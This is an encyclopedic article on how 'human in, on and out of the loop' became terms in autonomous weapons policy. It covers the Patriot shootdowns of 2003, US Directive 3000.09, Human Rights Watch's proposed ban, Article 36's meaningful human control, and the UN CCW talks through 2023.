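# Human in, on and out of the loop in autonomous weapons policy

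## How the loop terms reached weapons, up to 2011

In weapons policy, "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe three degrees of human control over an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no human input once someone has activated it. Governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued in these terms since 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons and the campaign group Human Rights Watch published its own version of the three definitions. By then, engineers had been modeling people as parts of control loops for decades, and since 1980 the US Navy had been installing guns that could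 find and shoot at a target unaided.

### Control loops and supervisors

A control loop measures something, compares the reading with a goal, acts to reduce the difference and measures again. A thermostat does this with a heater. A driver does it by watching the speedometer and adjusting the pedal, and engineers consider that driver a component of the loop. With cruise control, the driver sets a speed and the car holds it, while the driver watches the road and brakes if something goes wrong.

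Engineers call the cruise-control arrangement human supervisory control. The person sets goals and gives occasional instructions, while a computer with its own sensors and motors runs the fast inner loop. The name comes from the way a workplace supervisor directs subordinates without doing their work. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), the engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modeled the whole closed loop with the operator inside it, and then turned to computers that could help operators decide or carry out the decision for them. Supervisory control belongs to the third phase.

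The scale that later writers on weapons borrowed most often comes from research on underwater search and the recovery of objects from the seabed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranks the possible divisions of labor between person and computer from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to act, acts, and decides whether to tell anyone. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it picks an action, informs the person in time to stop it, and carries it out unless stopped. Level 6 assumes that the warning leaves the person enough time to respond, which is often untrue in air defense.

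In an attack, a sensor detects an object, and then a person or a computer identifies it, tracks it, selects it as a target and engages it, meaning fires at it. Some systems track an object before identifying it, because its flight path is much of the evidence for what it is. The loop terms depend on the last two steps, selecting and engaging. Automating the earlier steps does not by itself take a person out of the loop, and neither does using a missile that steers itself after launch, as long as a person chose its target. The simplest way to tell the terms apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

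| Term | For the weapon to fire, a person must | If the person then does nothing | Nearest 1978 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | select or approve the target | no shot | 5 |
| On the loop | activate the weapon and not stop it | the weapon fires | 6 |
| Out of the loop | activate the weapon | the weapon fires, with nobody placed to stop it | 10 |

The match with the scale is loose. A single weapon can sit at level 10 for tracking and at level 5 for firing.

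### Automatic fire since 1980

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defense against missiles. The U.S. Navy, which first installed it in 1980, describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill autonomously. In automatic mode, the gun runs that whole sequence, but the crew can hold fire. In manual mode, an operator has to give the firing command. According to *Last line of defense*, from the gun's maker, RTX, the current version adds control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before the gun engages.

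Aegis works like Phalanx, but for a whole ship rather than one gun. It links radar, computers and missiles "from detection to kill", in the words of the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), and its radar can track more than 100 targets at once. A captain can set it to fire only on an operator's command. Alternatively, the crew can enter criteria beforehand, such as speed, altitude and heading, and let the system fire at any track that meets them.

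Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, has the clearest documentation of the three, largely because of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on it for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system needs an operator's authorization to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode the operator can abort the missile in flight. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. Because the loop terms describe the mode in use, a list that classifies Patriot under only one of them will be wrong some of the time.

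Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where very little else was flying. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement, so crews switched to automatic. The Army judged the result a great success, and the mode stayed in use.

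An example with invented numbers shows how little time a person can have to veto a shot. A missile flies at a ship at 700 meters per second. The radar detects it at 14 km, and the ship must engage it by 4 km. The missile covers those 10 km in about 14 seconds (10,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 14.3). Identification takes 5 seconds, which leaves about 9 seconds for the veto. If four missiles arrive together and the computer identifies them all within the same 5 seconds, one person judging them one after another has about 2 seconds for each.

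A person who must approve each shot has the same 9 seconds, or 2, as a person who can only stop one. If time runs out in semi-automatic mode, the missile gets through, while in automatic mode the weapon fires, whatever the target turns out to be. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the debate for treating autonomy in lethal weapons as something still to come, and names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as existing examples.

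### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending to its base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British inquiry's findings, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. They had about one minute to decide, several times as long as in the example above, and they fired.

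The RAF board named eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The Army had trained its crews to engage early and to trust the system. Had this crew waited, the board thought, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture, and it had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using. On the Tornado's side, the encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. (When the board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the factors, it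 means a crew cut off from its headquarters. It does not mean a machine firing by itself.)

US Central Command reached a narrower conclusion, attributing the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and finding no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

According to the ministry, people decided to fire, which would put a human in the loop. That did not save the Tornado, because nearly everything the firing crew knew about the track came from the system whose output they were supposed to check. But Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's embrace of automatic mode, so the ministry's wording may make the crew's part sound more deliberate than it was.

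The second case was more clearly a failure on the loop. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, units put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On April 2, 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala when one Patriot battery mistakenly reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command center recorded it as one. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports left operators "increasingly confident".

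The officer in charge at the command center then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, this officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died. *The Washington Post* reported that the center had ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the center ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of the proper procedures, and two missiles were fired. That wording fits Hawley's account better than the *Post*'s.

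The accounts also differ on what the screens showed. Central Command said operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference produced a false missile track and that the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

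The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. But those engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition sorties, which the board put at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With 60 Patriot units watching that traffic, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur somewhere. The board faulted the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which had performed poorly in exercises and had not been fixed, and the weak links that could leave a battery "very much alone". (Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators made a similar complaint of "low situational awareness" about the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which fired on two US Navy jets in December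 2024.) The board also found that the largely automatic operating protocol would be needed under heavy missile attack but was a poor match for these conditions, and it asked for more operator control.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) argues that the crew's job had changed "by degrees" from operating the weapon to supervising it, but that training and staffing had not changed to match. The Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley identifies automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which others have since tested in experiments. Ten years later he was more pessimistic. US air defense had long required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and he wrote that in practice little more than a person's presence at the console could satisfy it.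 Hawley would keep automatic modes, because a crew that insists on judging every missile in a mass attack will lose. But he argues that people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then overruling it within a minute, and that a badly trained crew leaves the system effectively fully automatic.

### The Air Force plan of 2009

In June 2009, US Air Force leaders approved the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, which set out four decades of drone development. It forecast that people would increasingly move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they would watch the aircraft carry out some decisions.

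Speed was the main reason. The planners were thinking of a second loop, the military's "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle, in which the side that completes it faster has the advantage. They expected computers to cut the cycle to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047, and they saw adversaries pursuing automation too. They also wanted to save labor. Having one pilot direct several aircraft could reduce the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40%, and later a single pilot might command a swarm.

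The planners wanted commanders to set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for troops. People would still be able to override the aircraft "instantaneously". But nobody can veto a shot within a cycle measured in nanoseconds, so the override could only mean calling off the mission or changing the settings before the next engagement.

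The same pages also discussed aircraft that might go further and make combat decisions without human input. Political and military leaders would first have to decide whether machines should have that authority, in what circumstances, and who would answer for their mistakes. The planners asked for those decisions "in the near term", so that policy would guide the technology rather than lag behind it.

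## Three texts set the terms, 2012 and 2013

In 2009, Air Force planners wanted leaders to decide soon how much authority a machine should have over an attack. The answers that shaped later debate came between November 2012 and April 2013. Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets, the US Department of Defense wrote rules for developing them, and a small British group called Article 36 proposed a test for whether a person really controls an attack. They disagreed about how much human control an attack needs, which matters most when someone launches a weapon without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit.

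### "Losing Humanity"

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) published *Losing Humanity* on November 19, 2012. It sorts unmanned weapons, from remote-controlled drones to more autonomous systems, into three classes. In-the-loop weapons "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Out-of-the-loop weapons need no "human input or interaction".

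Human Rights Watch wrote that people often divided robotic weapons into these classes. It took its description of a robot, a machine that senses and acts as programmed, from an interview with the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", which it defined as all out-of-the-loop weapons, plus any on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that the person makes no practical difference. On this last point it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favored lethal autonomous robots but thought oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

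So a stop button alone does not keep a weapon outside the proposed ban. But Human Rights Watch did not specify how much supervision is enough, whether in seconds per decision or in weapons per operator. *Rage Against the Machines* (2012), a response from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, misread the ban as covering every weapon with a human overseer. The undefined threshold made that mistake easy to make.

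### The case for a ban and its critics

The case for the ban rests first on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect, and must use force only when militarily necessary. Human Rights Watch argued that applying these rules takes an understanding of other people that a machine would lack. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognize her fear and hold fire, whereas a robot might register one person running at it and two armed people. Human Rights Watch thought such robots would probably also violate the Martens clause, a provision that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

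Human Rights Watch argued on moral grounds that robots would weaken restraints on killing and on going to war. Compassion sometimes stops soldiers from killing, and a dictator's troops may refuse to fire on their own people, but robots would not refuse. Leaders who risk no troops may also go to war more readily, and civilians would then bear more of the harm. Human Rights Watch also judged that holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable for a robot's unlawful killing would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody could punish the robot itself.

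Benjamin Wittes (2012) replied in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, published on Lawfare, the national security site he edits. He argued that a total ban makes sense only if people outperform machines in every setting. If machines would spare more civilians in even a few settings, the ban would guarantee avoidable deaths. He imagined a weapon that hunts enemy submarines underwater, where there are almost no civilian vessels to hit by mistake, and a missile defense that works better when it does not wait for a person. He called himself agnostic about whether machines would do better, and objected to settling the matter in advance.

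In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful whatever the target, while a rifle is lawful even though someone can use it to murder a civilian. Schmitt thought very few autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves. Even one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could be lawful where there are no civilians, provided it cannot stray. To meet the proportionality rule, he suggested, people could set a conservative limit on civilian harm for each kind of target and adjust it as the fighting changed. He conceded that software was unlikely to judge military advantage well in the near future, but argued that people misjudge too. He cited the official investigation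 of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988, which concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

Schmitt also held that a person who launches an autonomous weapon where it is likely to cause excessive civilian harm has broken the law, even though the machine picked the target. That covers a reckless commander, but it is less helpful when a commander takes reasonable care and the weapon still kills the wrong people.

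In *John Dehn on Autonomous Robots and Targeting*, Dehn, writing from the US Military Academy at West Point, complained that Human Rights Watch had not made clear which targets it had in mind or what "selecting" one means. If an officer gives a weapon the features of an enemy uniform to look for, and the weapon attacks people who match, then in Dehn's view the officer has selected the targets, even without seeing them, and the weapon has only identified them.

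Kenneth Anderson, who wrote another early critique with Matthew Waxman, objected on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that Human Rights Watch was too confident about how technology would develop in the long run and about human empathy winning out over fear. Even some supporters of a ban disliked basing the case on what machines cannot do. One such supporter, commenting on the blog Duck of Minerva, warned that this argument would lead to disputes about the limits of AI and end in codes of ethics instead of a treaty. The commenter preferred a simpler principle, that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist whose post had prompted the comment, answered that campaigners often choose the argument most likely to move their audience.

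Human Rights Watch had written that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards". As critics said, this was a forecast about technology, and Human Rights Watch had little evidence for it. The narrower worry about robots among civilians was better founded. Dehn himself thought judging whether someone's behavior is hostile seemed "a particularly human endeavor".

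### Directive 3000.09

Two days after "Losing Humanity" appeared, the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to make sure that both commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force, but it does not define "appropriate". It does not require a human in the loop or use that phrase. Because commanders' judgment counts as well as operators', the wording allows a person to exercise that judgment when deciding to send the weapon, well before the weapon finds a target.

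Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (April 2013) credits the department with recognizing a "basic requirement" that a person be in the loop for lethal force. Yet the review also asks whether a single operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the "appropriate" standard, a question that could not arise if the policy required a person in the loop.

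The department defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot.

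Human Rights Watch and IHRC matched the department's terms with their own. "In the loop" corresponds to "semi-autonomous", and "on the loop" to "human-supervised autonomous". The nearest term to "out of the loop" is "autonomous weapon system", but the department also uses that term for weapons that an operator supervises and can switch off.

"Semi-autonomous" also doesn't correspond exactly to "in the loop". A "specific target group" could be four tanks that a pilot has seen on a road. But Human Rights Watch and IHRC paraphrased it as "types of targets", and Schmitt wrote of "categories of targets", which could mean every tank of a certain model. On the wider reading, an operator can select targets that nobody has found yet, so a semi-autonomous weapon could attack a particular target that no person has approved.

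Much of the Directive deals with engineering and training. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, look for unanticipated behavior, and test again after software changes. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time the commander and operator intended, or break off or request more human input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This last rule addresses the kind of failure that occurred near Karbala in 2003, when an officer readied the launchers without realizing that the batteries were in automatic mode. Human Rights Watch and IHRC doubted that any test could recreate an adaptive enemy well enough to prove that a fully autonomous weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances.

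Some weapons also needed senior review. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries of defense for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics all had to approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The rest went through ordinary procurement.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review under the 2012 text |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No, but on an unmanned platform it must not start choosing its own targets if communications fail |
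| Human-supervised weapon defending a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, without selecting people as targets | No |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic attack | No |
| Any other use of an autonomous weapon, including lethal force with nobody supervising | Yes, twice |

The exemption for supervised defenses suited weapons already in service, such as Phalanx and Aegis. The Directive did not apply at all to mines, cyber operations, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

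The policy was closer to a review process, although Human Rights Watch and IHRC called it "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, subject to waivers. The department could develop a lethal weapon that nobody supervised if the three officials agreed. In cases of "urgent military operational need", they could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive every requirement of the review except the legal one. The policy did not bind the CIA, which was then flying armed drones. It stayed in force until the department revised it in 2023.

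Soon after the Directive appeared, Carpenter quoted another analyst's summary of its approach on Duck of Minerva: "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men." She doubted that attacks on machines can be separated so neatly from attacks on people, since an attack on a generator can kill dialysis patients. She also noticed that the department had required an override only for the weapons it called human-supervised. It required clear procedures for deactivating the functions of every weapon, but this is weaker than requiring that someone be able to stop an attack in time.

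### Meaningful human control

The British government seemed to promise more. On March 26, 2013, Lord Astor, a defense minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Earlier that month he had written that no planned offensive system would be able to "prosecute targets without involving a human" in the command decision. The government still opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law was sufficient.

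Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) compared these promises with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, without asking anyone. It thought this would be "entirely legal" if the system could be shown to assess the law and the rules of engagement properly. The ministry expected good enough artificial intelligence in less than 15 years.

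Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets parameters for a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous. If setting them counts as control, a promise of human control doesn't rule anything out. The government came close to treating it as control in June, when the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt repeated Astor's assurances in the House of Commons. He added that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

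Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to try to close that gap. It wanted international law to require meaningful human control over every individual attack, and it listed some minimum conditions. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the reasons for treating an object as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

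Pressing a button is a positive action, but it gives the person no information. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". By the ministry's account, the Patriot that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a human in the loop. But its crew had so little information beyond what was on the screen that their control would probably fail Article 36's test.

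The words "individual attacks" matter too. Article 36 accepted that one attack might include several targets, but thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that people soon began using "meaningful human control" without those words, so that it could mean control over weapon systems in general or over certain functions of a weapon.

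The group also disagreed with the ministry about the law. The ministry treated proportionality as a problem that would be difficult for a machine to solve. Article 36 argued that software could not solve it at all, because the law requires a person to weigh civilian lives against military advantage and take responsibility for the choice. Better AI can weaken Human Rights Watch's claims about what robots cannot do, but not this argument. The argument is harder to put into practice, because "adequate" information is as undefined as "appropriate" judgment, and Article 36 asked the government to specify limits without proposing any. The group developed its criteria in later papers.

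### Three weapons under the three texts

In the first of three examples, a pilot picks out a tank and fires a missile that steers itself to the target. In the second, a ship's gun is set to fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it. In the third, a munition flies to an area, circles, and dives on any enemy radar it detects, with no link back to a person. None of the texts analyzes the third example, so its classifications below are inferences from the definitions.

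| Weapon | "Losing Humanity" | Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen tank | In the loop, outside the ban | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Probably acceptable, if the pilot knows enough about the target area |
| Ship's gun on automatic, with a sailor able to stop it | On the loop, outside the ban | Human-supervised autonomous, no senior review | Depends on limits of place and time |
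| Munition searching an area for radars | Out of the loop, inside the ban | Autonomous, with senior review, unless an operator selected the specific radars | Doubtful, and more so as the search gets longer or wider |

None of the three texts rules out the missile, because the pilot chose the tank. A missile that locks on after launch may hit anything its seeker detects when it switches on, so the Directive requires crews to follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view. The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the missile. If a crew fired the same missile down a road hoping it would find something, nobody would have selected a target.

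The ship's gun also passes, but for different reasons. The Department of Defense relied on the sailor's ability to stop the gun and on the gun's narrow job of defending a crewed ship. On an uncrewed boat, the same gun would need senior review. Human Rights Watch and IHRC relied on the gun's simplicity, calling such defenses "automatic" rather than autonomous because they run through a programmed sequence in a structured environment. Without that distinction, the gun could count as fully autonomous under their own rule about limited supervision, because a sailor with two seconds to judge each missile is barely supervising. The boundary between automatic and autonomous is still hard to place. Human Rights Watch and IHRC listed Israel's Iron Dome rocket defense as automatic, while Schmitt classed it as human-supervised autonomous.

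Nobody takes a positive action before each burst, so under Article 36's test the gun's defenders have to argue that the sailor understands what sets off the sensor and controls where and for how long it runs. Article 36 described that argument without endorsing it, and complained that the British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight the limits should be. Its press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) noted that some deployed weapons already made the final choice of target, and warned that greater freedom of movement would turn them into "killer robots".

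The texts differ on the radar-hunting weapon. Under Human Rights Watch's definitions, it is out of the loop because no person picks its target, and the proposed treaty would ban it. According to Dehn, however, Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch had tried to limit the report to weapons that kill people. Even that limit would not settle whether the ban covers this weapon, since a radar may have a crew beside it who could be killed in the attack.

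Under the Directive, the answer depends on the term "specific target group". If an operator has located three radars and sends the munition after those three, the munition is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. If the operator knows only that there may be radars in the area, the munition determines that a particular radar "is to be engaged", which the department defines as target selection, and the three officials have to approve it. A lawyer who followed Dehn's reasoning could object that the officer who programmed in the radar's signal had already selected the target. The department counts antiradiation weapons as electronic attack, but its exemption for electronic attack would not apply because it covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and this munition has a warhead.

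In Article 36's view, launching the munition is a positive action, but the person who launches it does not know which radar it will find or who will be nearby when it does. A ten-minute flight over open sea leaves much less to chance than a six-hour flight over a port city. The ministry's 2011 doctrine note similarly suggested that data from Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, and ALARM, an anti-radar missile, could support some autonomy against "easily distinguished targets in low clutter environments". The ministry expected the data to be of little help in the crowded cities and coastal waters where it thought future drones would have to operate.

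## UN talks and evidence on human supervision, 2014 to 2023

In November 2013, seven months after Article 36 proposed meaningful human control, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The CCW restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over. By 2023 the parties had not agreed on a treaty on LAWS, but most delegates had stopped classifying weapons by whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. They were asking instead what a person must know and do, and at what stage, to control an attack.

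### From loops to stages

By 2016, government experts broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons, but were less clear about what kind of control or how much. This summary comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of a meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held with 20 states and 14 individual experts. Human Rights Watch (2016) also saw "emerging agreement" that meaningful human control should be central to the talks.

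The Red Cross meeting shows why the loop labels were losing their appeal. The speakers on definitions found no clear line between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons, a distinction Human Rights Watch had used to exclude ships' guns from its proposed ban. Another speaker described C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. It counts as a human-on-the-loop weapon because it picks its own targets while someone watches. But the speaker said the commander still makes the decision to attack, by choosing when to switch the gun on and being able to switch it off. When a participant asked whether anyone could intervene at the speed the gun works, the answer was that it ran only for limited periods. On that view, much of the control comes from deciding when and for how long to run the gun, and the ability to intervene matters less.

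The GGE developed this idea in April 2018, when its chair set out four stages at which people and machines interact: research and development, testing and review, deployment and command, and use, which includes aborting an attack. Britain wanted to add national policy at the start and damage assessment at the end, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks. Delegates still disagreed about the attack itself. Japan thought a machine could select targets as long as a person initiated the attack, while others wanted people to control both steps. ICRAC (2018), a committee of scientists and scholars who favor robot arms control, welcomed the move away from "broad, brush-stroke terms", which it said included the loop labels and "appropriate human judgment".

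In November 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One requires that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and applies this to a weapon's whole life cycle. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* records that the GGE had agreed on the core of this principle a year earlier. Another principle, new in 2019, allows human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages, as long as it ensures compliance with international law. The principles are not binding, and none requires a person to approve an attack or be able to stop one.

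They therefore left governments a lot of discretion. In its commentary on them, the United States (2020) listed among the uses of autonomy a weapon that engages specific targets its operator "did not know of" when activating it. In September 2020, the US delegation told the GGE in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) that humanitarian law does not require "human control" as such. According to UNIDIR (2022), delegates by 2022 commonly distinguished three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, limits on where people use it, and interaction with it during use, which is the only kind the loop terms describe.

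### Control or judgment

Article 36 (2016) gave the fullest account of what meaningful control would involve. The group argued that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and repeated its earlier argument that pressing a button when a computer prompts it is not control. It derived four elements of meaningful control from these two premises.

The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand. Users need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon (including which objects it will mistake for targets) and the place where it will be used, including any civilians there. A person must make a timely judgment and choose to activate the weapon, and if it will operate for long, someone may need to be able to stop it. Both the commander and the wider organization that builds and maintains the weapon must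 be accountable.

Article 36's legal argument depends on the meaning of "attack". Humanitarian law places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must judge a specific target in the circumstances of the time. If a commander releases a weapon over a whole district for six hours and its strikes on twenty vehicles count as one attack, a single judgment at launch covers every strike, including those on streets the commander knew nothing about. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time make the outcome harder to predict, so the commander has less control. But Article 36 conceded that neither existing law nor its own elements fix the point at which a commander knows too little.

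Critics called "meaningful" vague. Article 36 answered that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments spelled out what they required.

The US delegation responded to the campaign for human control in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). It used nearly the same example as Article 36, an operator who may control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment if he or she is "only reflexively pressing a button". Article 36 concluded that control must include understanding, whereas the United States concluded that the measure should be whether the force does what commanders and operators intend, not whether they have control. It cited an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot afterward. The pilot briefly has less control, but the result is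 closer to what the pilot wants.

People can exercise this judgment before launch. A commander might confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, which would make its use comparable to shelling the complex. Or the weapon might detect radio emissions that enemy radars produce and civilian objects generally do not. The HARM anti-radar missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell already sense categories of targets and steer toward them. In these cases the commander has made the legal assessment and remains responsible for it, so the machine does not need to make one.

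The examples support the claim that judgment can come before launch, but they are easy cases. Almost everything inside the headquarters is a lawful target, and any pilot would want to avoid a hillside. To weigh the harm to civilians, a commander needs to know who is near a radar, and the radar's signal does not show that.

The two sides also disagreed about who should set limits. The United States thought international standards would soon be obsolete and that lessons about controlling one weapon often would not apply to another, so it wanted each government to review its own weapons under existing law. Article 36 had already argued that if autonomous weapons stretch the meaning of "an attack", the legal tests national reviewers apply become weaker just when reviewers need them. The United States also called meaningful human control "divisive". Reaching Critical Will objected that most states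 had come to support it. Both could be right, because a majority position can still be divisive in a body that decides by consensus.

Article 36 and the United States disagreed about what happens between launch and impact. Article 36 wanted states to agree on limits to how far and how long a weapon can operate on one human judgment, though it never demanded that someone steer the weapon or approve each shot. The United States would leave those limits to the commander's intentions and national review, but it never proposed to remove commanders' judgment.

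### Air defense crews under pressure

Both positions assume that the people involved can perform their roles. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined how well they do so with weapons already in service. They cataloged the automated functions of 28 air defense systems from around the world, then studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. The cases were Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

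Bode and Watts found that the shift Hawley had described in Patriot crews, from operating a weapon to supervising it, was more widespread. It left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", in which they have little to do until they must suddenly judge whether the computer is mistaken. Bode and Watts concluded that meaningful control requires an operator who understands how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, knows enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the machine's choice. They thought decades of practice had led armed forces to accept much less. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had written in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to fall within the bounds of meaningful human control, partly because a person could override them.

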